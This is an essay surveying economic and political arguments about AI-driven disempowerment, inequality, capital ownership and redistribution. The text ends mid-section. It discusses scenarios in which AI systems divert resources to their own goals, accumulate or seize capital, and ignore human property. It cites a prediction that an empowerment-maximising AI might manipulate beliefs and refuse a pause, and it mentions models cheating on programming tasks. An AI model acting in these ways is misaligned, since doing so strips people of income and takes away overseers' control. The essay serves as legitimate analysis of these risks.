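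Smith and Waldner doubt the overall picture. They say that the early studies measured oil wealth badly and that few later studies have separated the effect of oil from the effects of a country's history. Latin American oil producers have become democratic since the early 1980s, and so have Mexico and Indonesia. They find that any curse is overwhelmingly confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and that it disappears when they correct for the fact that the small oil principalities there are the ones that happened to survive. Oil may even have helped some new democracies to last.

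It also matters whether oil destroys democracy or only helps existing dictators stay in power. Jay Ulfelder found that autocracies with more resource income are less likely to become democracies, which is more relevant to China than to the United States. Nathan Jensen and Leonard Wantchekon found that democracy eroded more in resource-dependent African countries between 1994 and 1998, but most democratic reforms there were only a few years old. An established democracy that grew rich on AI would start from a stronger position.

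Oil income does not always leave citizens poor, either. Irwin and colleagues write that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is not true of Oman. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries had resource income of a little over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had had the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog attribute such differences to how much rulers fear for their survival. A credible threat of revolt can push an autocrat to build a welfare state, so rulers who do not need people's taxes may still look after their citizens out of fear. AI could weaken this motive as well, if it makes revolt hopeless.

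Oil states still need people to serve as soldiers and officials, and they have a reason to develop other industries because the oil will run out. AI might remove both limits, which would make its effect stronger than oil's. But oil money often comes straight to the government from foreign buyers, whereas AI income would mostly reach it as tax on private companies, many of whose shareholders and customers are also voters. Irwin and colleagues propose a token tax, a surcharge on AI use at the point of sale that would apply only to final consumers. A government that relied on this tax would need people who could afford AI services, so it would keep some interest in their incomes, unless it was supplying those incomes itself.

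### When elites no longer need the public

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) worries less about losing control to AI than about who controls the people who control it. Carvalho argues that owners of capital, skilled workers and labourers have always needed one another, but that once AI and robots can produce, invent and fight, elites will gain nothing from public education and have no incentive to support a universal basic income. Elites could then break off contact with everyone else, and might see no reason for the rest of the population to exist.

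Carvalho expects other forces to amplify the damage. Leading AI companies may absorb energy, logistics and other industries into what he calls an "AI black hole", and governments that want growth and military strength may protect them. People may also become less capable, because competition from AI gives them less reason to learn and fewer successful people to copy. Forecasts usually compare AI with a fixed human standard, which leaves out this decline. An AI that scores 90 where people score 100 would overtake them without improving if their skills fell by more than a tenth.

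In Carvalho's scenario GDP could shrink dramatically, while Kulveit and colleagues mostly imagine a booming economy. Carvalho presents it as a tail risk, unlikely but bad enough to plan for. The two accounts also have different implications for competition policy. Carvalho regards it as a critical tool because it would limit the power of a few companies. Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition forces firms and states to hand decisions to AI, so breaking up the leading companies could speed up the loss of control even as it spread the profits.

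The economist and Nobel laureate Roger Myerson expects power to concentrate well before AI can do everything. Myerson (2026), in *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, divides workers into networkers, who could do their jobs from home over the internet during the covid-19 pandemic, and caretakers, who had to be physically present. Motors replaced muscle and electric communication made human brains more useful, so millions of office jobs appeared in the twentieth century. The educated middle class that filled them may have helped democracy spread. AI works on the same digital information as networkers, so it can in principle replace any of them. Large organisations could then grow larger with fewer people directing them.

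In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario for 2030, workers' total pay holds steady as income moves from cognitive workers to other workers. Myerson's argument suggests that this would not preserve workers' influence. An electrician might earn more, for example, but would not take over the investment decisions that a displaced manager used to help make. The labour share could hold up while fewer people had a say in large organisations.

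Myerson suggests taxing AI to pay for human education. Firms have a reason to prefer machines to training workers, because a trained employee can ask for more money, and children in places that lose jobs may grow up without seeing adults do work they could do themselves. He also wants to strengthen the local foundations of political institutions. He had already argued in *Outlook for democracy and democratic institutions* (Myerson, 2021) that independently elected local governments are essential to civil society. Stronger local institutions could protect people whose work stays local, though they would give them no direct power over a global company.

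### Job loss as an alignment risk

Some writers on AI safety treat job loss as an alignment risk in its own right. Mass unemployment would cut tax revenue and destabilise politics, leaving governments less able to deal with a dangerous AI system. Governments might also cut funding for alignment research.

Job loss could also make any alignment failure more harmful. A reader of Tom Davidson's essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* commented that if people remained economically indispensable, even fairly serious misalignment might not be catastrophic. Another participant replied that even terribly misaligned governments have mostly not starved or killed a large part of their population, and that this holds only while they need those people. On this view, employment gives a misaligned system or institution a reason to keep people alive, though it does not make AI behave better.

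Nobody has estimated how large the margin is. In one respect, Pinter's model also suggests the opposite, because its agents divert less computing capacity as they take over more of the workers' tasks. Unemployment could strengthen oversight if angry voters forced governments to restrain AI companies.

### Does the argument need misaligned AI?

Davidson worries more about AI systems that seek power and people who use AI to stage coups than about gradual disempowerment. He thinks the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either rely on misaligned AI or end with a few people in charge. He can imagine everyone losing control even though AI is aligned, but guesses that this is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

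He argues that workers would lose their wages, but some people would still own the capital, and aligned AI could invest it for them. If AI systems earned wages, competition from new copies would push those wages down towards the cost of running the systems, and governments could tax whatever was left. People would still have the money, so they would decide which cultural products sold. He thinks a few dozen people control the leading states and AI companies, and he sees little reason for them to compete until they all lost power when truthful AI advisers could warn them.

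Jan Kulveit, the lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, answered that property rights are only as secure as the state that enforces them, so a society living on capital income depends more on the state. Davidson asked why, since everyone's property already depends on the state. Someone replied on Kulveit's behalf that a worker who loses their savings can keep earning, while a pensioner who loses their pension may starve.

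They also disagree about formal power. Kulveit notes that Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, though the king has almost no say in how the government uses them. Another commenter objected that kings did not lose power gradually. Charles I and Louis XVI were executed, James II was deposed, and later monarchs gave up power partly because they remembered those examples. If that is the right comparison, it supports the fear of a violent takeover more than a slow one.

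Kulveit's harder question for Davidson is whom a government's AI would be aligned with. If it serves the institution, elected leaders may end up approving decisions they did not make. Davidson replied by asking why leaders who saw this coming would not change the AI's goals. If the AI instead serves the president personally, a republic becomes a dictatorship. Neither arrangement protects ordinary citizens, and Davidson accepts that power may concentrate.

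The dispute is partly about what "aligned" means. Kulveit uses it for AI that does what its developer wants and resolves conflicts between those wants without doing anything egregiously bad. If it meant AI that carried out humanity's considered wishes, he would agree that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment need misalignment or concentrated power. Davidson says that even under Kulveit's weaker definition, he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about power-seeking AI.

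Davidson also tried to make the strongest opposing case. In his scenario, about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs compete, and the AI systems that give their users an edge also spend resources on worthless goals of their own. To stay competitive, people accept a tiny benefit while the systems take more than 99% for themselves. Ideologies that excuse this arrangement become widespread, and companies stop selling AI that tells customers what they are losing. Davidson found the story more convincing than he had expected, but thought such a large cultural change unlikely, partly because the older generation would no longer die off.

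One *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author suggested a simpler route, in which someone accepts a deal to be rich and powerful for a hundred years, after which their AI does as it pleases. Each person who takes the deal gains an advantage now, which pressures others to take it too. Competition might also keep people from using aligned AI if it costs more or performs worse. In that case, the AI in use would be misaligned even though researchers had solved the technical problem, which makes the disagreement narrower than it first seems.

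Some critics reject the premise that institutions will no longer need people at all. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), argue that artificial general intelligence does not promise a truly post-human bureaucracy. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a legal form for holding AI agents liable, points out that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues also expect people to keep those rights, but doubt that votes would still change anything once officials depended on AI for advice and on AI companies for revenue.

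Davidson would also leave much of the work until later, because a slow process gives people time to see it and respond, and AIs doing research more than 100 times as fast as people might meanwhile fix moderate misalignment. He does not think handing decisions to AI is always a loss, since aligned AI could be better informed and less selfish than human leaders. The case for acting early is that the process weakens the institutions people would use to respond, and that the change looks like prosperity while it is still easy to reverse.

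### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, finds it implausible that the public would stay passive. He argues that gradual scenarios include only feedback that increases the danger and leave out feedback that counters it, such as political movements against AI, conflict between groups, and countries adopting AI at different speeds or in different ways. How people interpret a threat also changes what happens. If depositors believe a sound bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Similarly, the expectation of advanced AI could cause upheaval before the technology arrives, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity".

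Jedlička's criticism is fairer to the story than to the argument. Kulveit and colleagues discuss strikes, regulation, protest and redistribution, and explain why each might fail. But they do not compare the strength of these forces with that of the pressures towards AI, so their conclusion that the pressures win is a judgement. There are already signs of pushback, such as the economists' "We Must Act Now" statement of July 2026. Issuing a statement is easy, though, and the economists want a change of direction without giving up the income from AI. Resistance might also end badly. Jedlička uses it to argue for a wider range of possible futures, including reversals and abrupt changes, but does not claim that it makes them safe.

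### Attempts to measure disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of GDP separately from labour's and capital's, along with the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, the amount AI spends without supervision, and the complexity of new laws. Researchers since then have mostly measured AI's effects on individual people instead.

The largest empirical study is *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines real conversations with AI assistants for signs of "situational disempowerment", a loss of autonomy in a particular situation. Some users treated the assistant as an authority, and some appeared to follow complete scripts it had written for personal decisions involving their values. Among conversations that users submitted as feedback, those with potential for disempowerment became more common over time. The study could not establish why, and people who send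 feedback may not be typical users. It also measured the risk in conversations, not whether anyone lost control of their life.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) defines a numerical index for a person who takes advice from an AI system:

disempowerment = value the person could attain alone − value they can expect with the adviser

The person's original goals determine both values. If someone could reach 60 alone but can expect only 45 after a year of advice, the index is 15. If good advice lets them expect 70 instead, the index is −10. In the paper's model, the adviser gains influence through use, which worsens the outcome the person can still secure by ignoring the advice, although their goals have not changed. The index does not cover advice that changes the goals themselves, which the paper leaves for later work. This is a large omission for anyone worried that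 AI might alter what people want through culture.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) combines individuals' power into a single measure that an AI system would try to increase. The paper predicts that such a system would ask people for confirmation and make commitments to them. It might also manipulate people's beliefs, sometimes refuse a pause, and widen the power gap between itself and individual humans. The measure does not yet include people's power to influence one another, so it misses much of what voters, managers and trade unions do.

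Gradual disempowerment still lacks basic definitions for whole societies. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says that even within the armed forces, a formal framework is needed to define it clearly. Counting AI decisions would not be enough, because two companies may both let AI choose all their suppliers while managers at only one of them can still understand and reverse a choice.

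## Who keeps the income from capital: "Capital in the 22nd Century" and its critics

Tom Davidson's case against gradual disempowerment assumes that people will still own the capital once AI has taken their jobs, but it leaves open which people would own it and whether they could keep it. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argued that once machines can do all work, nearly all income will go to capital, and inequality will then grow without limit unless governments tax capital heavily. Some economists replied that workers would keep a larger share of income than Trammell and Patel predicted. Several writers on AI safety replied that no human owner, rich or poor, could count on keeping the income from capital.

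### Why automation would remove the brake on inequality

The essay's title refers to a 2013 book by the French economist Thomas Piketty, who argued that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more of their income and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think this is wrong about the past, because machines have needed workers, so whenever the rich added capital, its return fell and wages rose. They compare capital owners to a small group who own every oasis in a desert. If all of them dig more wells, water becomes so cheap that they earn less in total, and everyone else gains. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital has not easily substituted for labour in the United States.

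Full automation would end this correction. "Capital in the 22nd Century" defines it as a state in which machines can make every good, or a close substitute for it, and capital is abundant. Robots would stay useful however many there were, because they would not need people to operate them. People might still work, even for high wages, but if wages doubled while the income from machines grew a thousandfold, the labour share would fall from 60% to 0.3%. The formal model in Restrepo (2025) also ends with a very small labour share, and wages in it settle at the cost of the computing needed to reproduce a person's work.

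### How unequally Americans own capital

The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put the American figure at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth, and they estimate well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. The richest 1% of Americans own 54% of those shares, the next 9% own 39%, the next 40% own 6% and the poorest half own 1%, so if all income came from shares, the poorest half would receive 1% of it.

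If everyone's wealth consisted of the same mix of assets, full automation would raise the income Gini from 0.42 to about 0.75. Trammell and Patel expect a larger increase because the poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in property, usually their own homes, and a modest house contributes nothing to an automated economy. The fastest-growing firms are also often private, and small investors can rarely buy into them. Private firms hold 19% of American corporate capital, up from 8% in 2000.

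Differences in saving then widen the gap. If two people have equal fortunes that earn 20% a year, and one reinvests 90% of the income while the other reinvests 50%, their fortunes grow by 18% and 10% a year. After 50 years the first is 33 times as rich as the second. If everyone saved at the same rate, earned the same return, paid the same tax and suffered no shocks, inequality would settle at a high level, such as a Gini of 0.95. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

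Poor countries have been able to catch up by importing equipment that makes their workers more productive, but this would stop working once production no longer needs workers. To a first approximation, countries' incomes per person would stay in proportion to the capital they started with.

### The proposed tax on capital

Trammell and Patel want a steeply progressive tax on capital, coordinated worldwide. They would also tax large inheritances and top up small ones. People care less about money they leave to their heirs than about money they will spend themselves, so a tax on inheritance should reduce saving by less than other taxes on capital would.

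Redistribution becomes easier because governments no longer have to let people keep their earnings to encourage hard work. But it also becomes easier to move capital away from taxes. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, and one raises its tax, so all new investment goes to the other. At an interest rate of 5%, the low-tax country has twice as much of the investor's capital after about a decade. At 100%, this takes less than a year. A tax on land and minerals would avoid this problem, but natural resources earn only about 5% of world income.

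"Capital in the 22nd Century" accepts that its proposed tax would slow growth, which in an automated economy comes from saving. A note added in January 2026 acknowledges that a flat tax on consumption, with the revenue paid out equally to everyone, would avoid this slowdown. But a consumption tax would not stop ownership from concentrating, and the paper argues that ordinary people should own capital partly because ownership brings power.

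### Does the labour share have to reach zero?

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) accepts that AI may push the labour share down a long way, but he disputes that it would fall to zero. In his view, that would happen only if machines became perfect substitutes for people or capital grew without limit. Capital would grow without limit only if the return on one more machine always exceeded what investors require, however many machines there were. Albrecht reports that Séb Krier of Google DeepMind also concludes that the zero-labour economy is a "knife-edge" case.

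The production function that Autor and Kausik use shows what is at stake. With an elasticity of substitution σ above 1, the return on another machine falls as machines accumulate, but never below

A × α^(σ ÷ (σ − 1)).

If A is 1, α is 0.5 and σ is 2, the floor on the return to capital is 25% a year. Investors need to cover depreciation plus a return for waiting, which Albrecht puts at 3% to 5%. If machines lose 10% of their value each year and investors want 3% for waiting, they need 13%. That is below the floor, so capital grows forever and the labour share falls towards zero. If machines lose 30% a year, which Albrecht considers plausible for cutting-edge AI hardware, investors need 33%, so they stop adding capital at about ten units per worker and the labour share settles at 24%.

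"Knife-edge" overstates this, because a wide range of values lies on each side of the threshold. The depreciation argument also has a gap. Most of Albrecht's 30% is obsolescence, which happens because next year's machines are better or cheaper. If equivalent machines become 25% cheaper each year, a dollar buys a third more of them next year, and the 25% floor becomes 33%. Continued progress therefore tends to lift the return above the hurdle it creates. Perfect substitution also would not make labour worthless straight away, as Albrecht says. A worker would still earn what a machine earns for the same work, as in Restrepo's model, and the labour share would vanish only as machines multiplied.

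Albrecht's case against the tax is stronger, at least while wages still matter. Savers who insist on 3% after tax will invest less until the pre-tax return rises enough to cover the tax. In the example with 30% depreciation, a 50% tax on the net return eventually cuts capital per worker by almost half and wages by 21%. Even if workers received all the revenue, they would be about 6% worse off than without the tax.

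The trade-off changes once the economy is fully automated. With 10% depreciation and savers who consume 3% of their wealth a year, the same tax would cut long-run growth from 12% a year to 4.5%. But without the tax, someone who owned nothing and could not sell their labour would get nothing, however fast the economy grew.

According to *On Comparative Advantage and AGI*, Krier also built a tool to illustrate comparative advantage, the idea that people can gain from trading with someone who is better at everything. A surgeon who types faster than any secretary still hires one, because an hour spent typing is an hour not spent on surgery. Jan Kulveit responds in *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* (February 2026) that an AI system can start another copy of itself, so typing costs it only the price of running that copy. If future AI replaces human labour as cheaply as current AI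 replaces routine copywriting, he writes, the theory is compatible with a wage 10,000 times below the legal minimum. People could not live on that wage, even though they would still have a comparative advantage.

### Would people keep paying for human work?

Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, offered a different defence of the labour share. He told Patel in June 2026 that customers value many services more when a person takes part. AI might do all of a doctor's paperwork and diagnosis, for instance, while patients pay extra for a human to deliver the news and support them. Imas calls such work the relational sector.

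In one of Imas's experiments, people bid real money for an art print. They bid much more for a unique print by a human artist than for one by AI. When the print was one of 500 copies, bids for the human one fell a lot and bids for the AI one did not change. Buyers seem to have paid for a connection with the artist, which may be hard to supply to millions of customers. Imas says economists lack the data to tell which jobs would carry such a premium, or how large it would be.

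Trammell took up the strongest version of this argument himself in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought. He imagines a person whose satisfaction is

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L)),

where K is the amount of machine-made goods they consume and L the amount of human-made goods. This person barely cares about human work. Machines alone can provide 10 units of satisfaction, and people can add at most 1. But there is only so much human work to go round, while machine-made goods keep multiplying. If human work stays at 1 per person and prices reflect the value of one more unit, the results are:

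| Machine-made goods per person (K) | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of one more machine-made unit | 3.68 | 1.35 | 0.07 | 0.0005 |
| Value of one more human-made unit | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Share of spending on human work | 9% | 12% | 52% | 99% |

Machine-made goods become so plentiful that people hardly value an additional one, and nearly all spending goes to human work. Richer people also spend a larger fraction of their budgets on it. At the prices in the K = 5 column, where the average budget is 1, someone with a budget below 0.38 buys only machine-made goods, while a very rich person spends about five sixths of any extra money on human work. Trammell writes that most growth models leave out this effect because they lump all goods together as "output".

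He nevertheless expects the labour share to approach zero, mainly because the formula keeps the range of machine-made goods fixed. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would soon have all the horses, cheese and yurts they wanted and would spend the rest on singers. Instead, inventors came up with cars and smartphones, and singing is still a negligible part of the economy. To allow for new goods, Trammell changes the first part of the formula to N(1 − e^(−K/N)), where N rises as the range of machine-made goods expands. When K reaches 100, human work receives 99% of spending if N is still 10, but 1% if N has grown to 100.

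The argument also leaves out time. A concert takes an evening, and a person who could spend that evening on something much better might not go even if the ticket were free. Human work is also not the only thing that will stay scarce, since natural beaches will too. And some buyers may always want more capital. For example, an army wants more weapons than its rival, and a billionaire competing to be the richest gains nothing by hiring more musicians.

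Neither side can settle this with current data. Trammell cites a 2023 study by Hubmer, which found that richer Americans spend a larger fraction of their budgets on labour-intensive goods. The American labour share fell anyway, because technology kept creating new uses for capital. But Trammell concedes that people may never prefer a machine to Lionel Messi, and that labour has resisted replacement far better than other products. He compares labour to brands such as Coca-Cola's original drink, whose share of American soda sales fell from over 50% in 1940 to under 20%. This analogy assumes that people feel about one another roughly as they feel about a brand. And if the labour share held up only because of a few star performers, most workers would be no better off than in his forecast.

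Patel raised a further difficulty with Imas. Only people care whether a person made their coffee. When people buy machine-made goods, their money goes to the machine economy, and a factory run by robots has no reason to spend it on baristas. The price of human work therefore depends on human customers' share of the world's income.

### The assumptions Kulveit finds missing

Economists who write about advanced AI, Kulveit argues, change a few numbers in their models and leave the rest of the world as it is. He names *Capital in the 22nd Century* as an example, along with Acemoglu's low estimate of AI's effect on output. He objects to several assumptions that such work rarely states:

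- Only people consume. If AI systems control resources and have goals of their own, their spending should count as consumption, and nothing guarantees that production serves people.
- People know what they want. Kulveit compares future humans to five-year-olds, whose parents can change their wishes by pointing out consequences or showing them something new.
- Property is secure. In practice, ownership is often an entry in a database belonging to a company or the state, and it depends on the state's protection, as Kulveit also told Davidson.
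- Capital is a thing that somebody owns, and labour is something people do. AI could multiply like capital and make decisions like a worker, and it might own itself.

He thinks these assumptions fail by default because they all rest on people having power that full automation takes away. In a comment on Trammell and Patel's essay, he applies the argument of *Gradual Disempowerment*, saying that the state's dependence on its citizens would fall at roughly the same time as the labour share.

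Trammell and Patel had considered the danger to democracy. They suggest that people might keep political power even when nobody needs their work, because ordinary citizens could still do great damage, for example with engineered viruses. They hope that some milder form of this leverage could give people a say in how governments share resources. Kulveit answers that viruses kill people but do little to a state that runs on machines. A government that feared its citizens for this reason would want fewer of them, or would keep them where they could do no harm.

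To show how hidden assumptions add up, Kulveit imagines an analysis that relies on ten, each with a 60% chance of being right. The conclusion then holds in only 0.6% of cases (0.6 to the tenth power). This calculation treats the assumptions as independent, but those behind Trammell's essay are linked. If AI reliably did what people wanted, secure property, human consumers and working courts would all become much more likely. In the discussion that followed, Kulveit personally estimated that the essay's assumptions had around a 1 in 100 chance of holding on the path he expects.

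One reader asked which results the missing assumptions would overturn, since the labour share would still fall if AIs were consumers. This is a fair point about the first half of Trammell and Patel's argument, but Kulveit's criticism applies to the second half, in which the income from capital goes to rich people and their heirs.

### Can owners lose their place without losing their property?

Beren Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, argues that humans could lose their economic dominance peacefully, with all their property rights intact. He compares humanity to the landowning aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics, and industry needed enormous investment, yet within one or two centuries they had become minor players.

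He blames several things. Wealth moved from land into factories and railways, and most of the growth went to new firms that investors in the old economy did not own. Investing in everything would have solved this, but even today nobody can buy a share of every start-up. Landlords could not capture the gains by raising rents, because factory owners knew what a site was worth and landlords did not. Shareholders also have limited control over the managers who run their firms, and this problem would be worse if the managers were AI systems that worked faster and knew more than the shareholders.

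A small leak of wealth to newcomers in each generation is enough, Millidge writes, to dilute the original owners' share towards nothing. The size of the leak matters a great deal, though. Suppose the economy doubles ten times, the owners reinvest everything, and some fraction of their gains goes to newcomers in each round:

| Gains that go to newcomers | Original owners' share of the economy | Original owners' wealth compared with the start |
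|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 974 times |
| 10% | 60% | 613 times |
| 50% | 6% | 58 times |

At 1% the owners would keep most of the economy through any amount of growth that seems physically possible. Millidge thinks newcomers today probably take more than half, which would dilute the owners' share quickly. In every row the original owners become far richer, and he expects the same for humans who invest well. They could live in great abundance while their share of the economy, and their control of it, shrank.

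But the newcomers in the Industrial Revolution were people. A user of the forum LessWrong replied to Millidge that aristocrats were individuals, and that many gained from industry or became industrialists. Turnover among human owners would weaken Trammell and Patel's forecast that today's richest families will inherit the future, but humanity's share would fall only if AI systems kept what they earned. Millidge assumes there will be independent AI agents that can do this, though he sees little direct economic reason to build them. He expects them to come from mistakes, hostile people or a gradual increase in the autonomy of ordinary systems, and he wants regulation to prevent AI populations that can trade, copy themselves and support themselves.

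### Economics or alignment?

The argument over the labour share is about how easily machines replace people, how fast machines lose value and what customers will want. These are economic questions, and better data could in principle narrow the disagreement. The argument over who keeps the capital income is mainly about alignment and political power. Trammell and Patel explore what follows from Piketty's picture of inequality in an automated economy, and say they will not try to combine it with every other effect of AI. They assume that the robots work for the people who own them.

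Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, lists the forecast's assumptions in *Dos Capital*. Humans must survive, remain the main holders of capital and invest sensibly although AI outthinks them, and everyone must respect private property at any scale. He thinks extreme inequality follows from these assumptions by simple arithmetic, but he doesn't expect to see such a world. He quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares relying on legal ownership against a superintelligence to waving a claim written on an index card at the sea. The technology analyst Ben Thompson, in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, also finds it odd that AI could become so capable and still obey human owners under the property law of 2025.

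Shareholders' income therefore depends on AI systems behaving well. The systems that run the factory must pay shareholders the profit, the systems that keep the share register must keep their entries unaltered, and any machines that do the work of courts and police must enforce their claims. If AI systems diverted most of what a fully automated firm produced, as Pinter's agents do with computing capacity, the labour share would still be zero and the legal capital share 100%, but the human owners would receive very little.

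Property might also survive with AI that is only moderately well aligned. A co-author of AI 2027, a scenario for the arrival of superhuman AI, defends this possibility in a discussion of *On Owning Galaxies*. AI companies already publish specifications under which their models should serve users and obey the law. If powerful AI systems follow documents like these, they would uphold existing property as a good employee would. Nobody would need to teach them a complete theory of justice, and there would be little time to replace the economic system. The co-author adds that if AI is misaligned, nobody gets anything.

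Other participants doubted that training gets this far, since current models still cheat on programming tasks. Some thought a chief executive could change the specification at the right moment. The co-author replied that this would take a conspiracy among staff who have tended to leave and start competing companies when they disagreed with the boss.

Aligning AI with its owner would not guarantee that people keep the income from capital either. Kulveit gives the example of a philanthropist who sets up an AI-run foundation to advance science and keeps people out of its management because they would be less reliable. The AI follows its instructions, but the foundation reinvests all its income, and no living person receives the money or decides how to use it. Trammell and Patel's own forecast includes something close to this case, since they expect charitable trusts to hold a growing share of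 capital. In Korinek and Balwit's terms, such a foundation is directly aligned, and whether it is socially aligned depends on how much the rest of humanity gains from its science.

The tax on capital needs the same conditions as private ownership, and also a government that answers to people without capital. Mowshowitz thinks that if people kept control, a very small tax would let everyone live in comfort. He is much less worried than Patel about one person owning a galaxy while another has a good income and a long life, although he accepts that great wealth can buy political power.

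Guive Assadi has proposed giving AI systems property of their own instead of hoping that they will respect other people's. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), a podcast episode, he argues that AIs who owned things would not want to steal from humans, because theft would undermine a system they valued too. Mowshowitz replies that AIs could agree to respect one another's property while taking ours. Powerful humans have often done this to groups that had wealth but no way to defend it.

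## When AI systems own capital and trade with people

If AI systems could own property, as Guive Assadi proposes, some of the economy's income would go to them instead of to people. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026), a survey of policies for sharing the gains from AI, allows for this possibility. Its framework can be used to work out how much income people would lose to these systems and which policies would stop working as a result.

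### Income that leaves the population

Output in the framework comes from physical capital (K), human cognitive work (H) and AI services (AI). Capital includes buildings and equipment as well as computers and robots. Every machine needs a person or an AI system to operate it, so capital and cognitive work are complements. Before taxes and transfers, people's total income is

wH + (1 − ζ_K) × rK + (1 − ζ_AI) × p × AI,

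where w is the wage, r is what a unit of capital earns and p is the price of AI services. The Greek letter zeta (ζ) marks the fraction of capital income or AI income that goes to someone outside the population.

Growiec and colleagues define these fractions for a country where foreigners own some of the machines or AI. If the country's capital earns 100 and foreigners own 30% of it, residents receive 70. They would also receive 70 if AI systems owned that 30%.

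The comparison with foreign ownership works for one country but not for the world. Income that one country pays to foreign owners goes to people in another, so ζ is zero for humanity as a whole unless AI systems own some of the capital. Foreign owners are people who buy things other people make, and governments can tax their factories. An AI owner might spend all its income on more computers and might not pay tax.

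### Five scenarios, from tool to ruler

In the first three scenarios, people own all the AI, and the outcome depends on how easily AI can replace human work. The paper gives a production function but no numbers, so the numbers below are illustrative. In this example, human work stays constant while AI services grow a hundredfold and physical capital tenfold. The elasticity of substitution between capital and cognitive work is 0.5. The elasticity between human work and AI is also 0.5 when AI is a tool, but the two are perfect substitutes when AI is transformative.

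| | Start | AI as a tool | Transformative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 331 | 1,669 |
| Paid to workers | 25 | 273 | 3 |
| Paid to owners of AI | 25 | 3 | 273 |
| Paid to owners of physical capital | 50 | 55 | 1,393 |

When AI is a tool, human work is the bottleneck. AI services become so plentiful that they earn almost nothing, and workers gain most of the extra income. (Investors would probably build fewer machines in this case, which would leave capital with a larger share than it has here.)

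Under partial automation, AI does some essential tasks alone and workers crowd into the rest. AI's share of income may stay high for longer, but Growiec and colleagues expect it to fall eventually, because spending shifts towards work that only people can do. Inequality rises and then returns towards its earlier level.

With transformative AI, physical capital replaces people as the bottleneck, because software is easy to copy and robots are not. If AI services grew another hundredfold and capital another tenfold, capital would receive 98% of income and AI software most of the rest. Growiec and colleagues expect capital's share to approach 100%, so that income inequality depends only on who owns machines.

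The shrinking share of AI software depends on competition. Growiec and colleagues describe the AI industry as prone to natural monopoly, and a monopolist could keep its prices high even if its software cost almost nothing to copy.

In the fourth scenario, a dual human–AI economy, AI systems control income of their own. Companies might hand over that control because it raises profits, or AI systems might take it. They could hold the income as legal persons, through authority to sign for their parent companies, through human front men, or illegally. The AI systems respect human property and accumulate capital alongside people, but their part of the economy grows faster, so ζ_K approaches 1.

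Two economies on one planet may come into conflict over land, energy and minerals. In the fifth scenario, AI systems strong enough to ignore human property rights take all the capital and run the economy themselves. People would then get only what the systems allowed them, possibly nothing, and might not survive.

### Falling inequality among people who are losing ground

Growiec and colleagues point out that inequality among people could fall in the dual economy. In the earlier example, ten workers earn equal pay and one of them owns all the capital in human hands. For simplicity, total wages stay at 60 and ζ is the same for capital and AI income.

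| | Before AI | People own everything | AI systems own 90% | AI systems own 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total income | 100 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Capital and AI income | 40 | 940 | 1,940 | 9,940 |
| Part of it that people receive | 40 | 940 | 194 | 99 |
| People's income, with wages | 100 | 1,000 | 254 | 159 |
| People's share of total income | 100% | 100% | 13% | 1.6% |
| Richest person's share of people's income | 46% | 95% | 79% | 66% |

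As AI systems go from owning nothing to owning 99%, the richest person's share of human income falls from 95% to 66%. The other nine people each have an income of 6 in every column. Inequality falls only because the richest person loses almost nine tenths of their income to AI systems.

The fall in inequality among people also depends on what happens to the capital they own. If that capital kept earning 940 while total capital and AI income grew to 94,000, people would receive about 1% of all income, but inequality among them would be as high as when they owned everything. It falls only if their capital income shrinks relative to their wages. Growiec and colleagues think this may happen because the human part of the economy would carry on separately, with its own workers and machines and with AI as a tool at most. A country that tracked only inequality among its citizens could then record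 an improvement while their share of all income fell to almost nothing.

### Which redistributive policies would work

A universal basic income is a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. Growiec and colleagues stress that its effect on inequality depends on who pays for it. If two people with incomes of 10 and 90 each pay half in tax and split the revenue equally, they end up with 30 and 70.

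Universal basic capital gives everyone a right to a share of capital income instead of a cash payment. In one proposal, large firms transfer part of their stock market value to a public fund, which issues equal shares to all citizens. A firm's contribution could depend on its domestic sales, so that it could not avoid contributing by moving its headquarters abroad. People must not be able to sell these shares or accumulate more, or ownership would become concentrated again.

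The table gives the long-run effect of each policy in an economy where people own all the AI and the government pays out the revenue from each tax as a basic income. The results are similar under partial automation and after transformative AI arrives.

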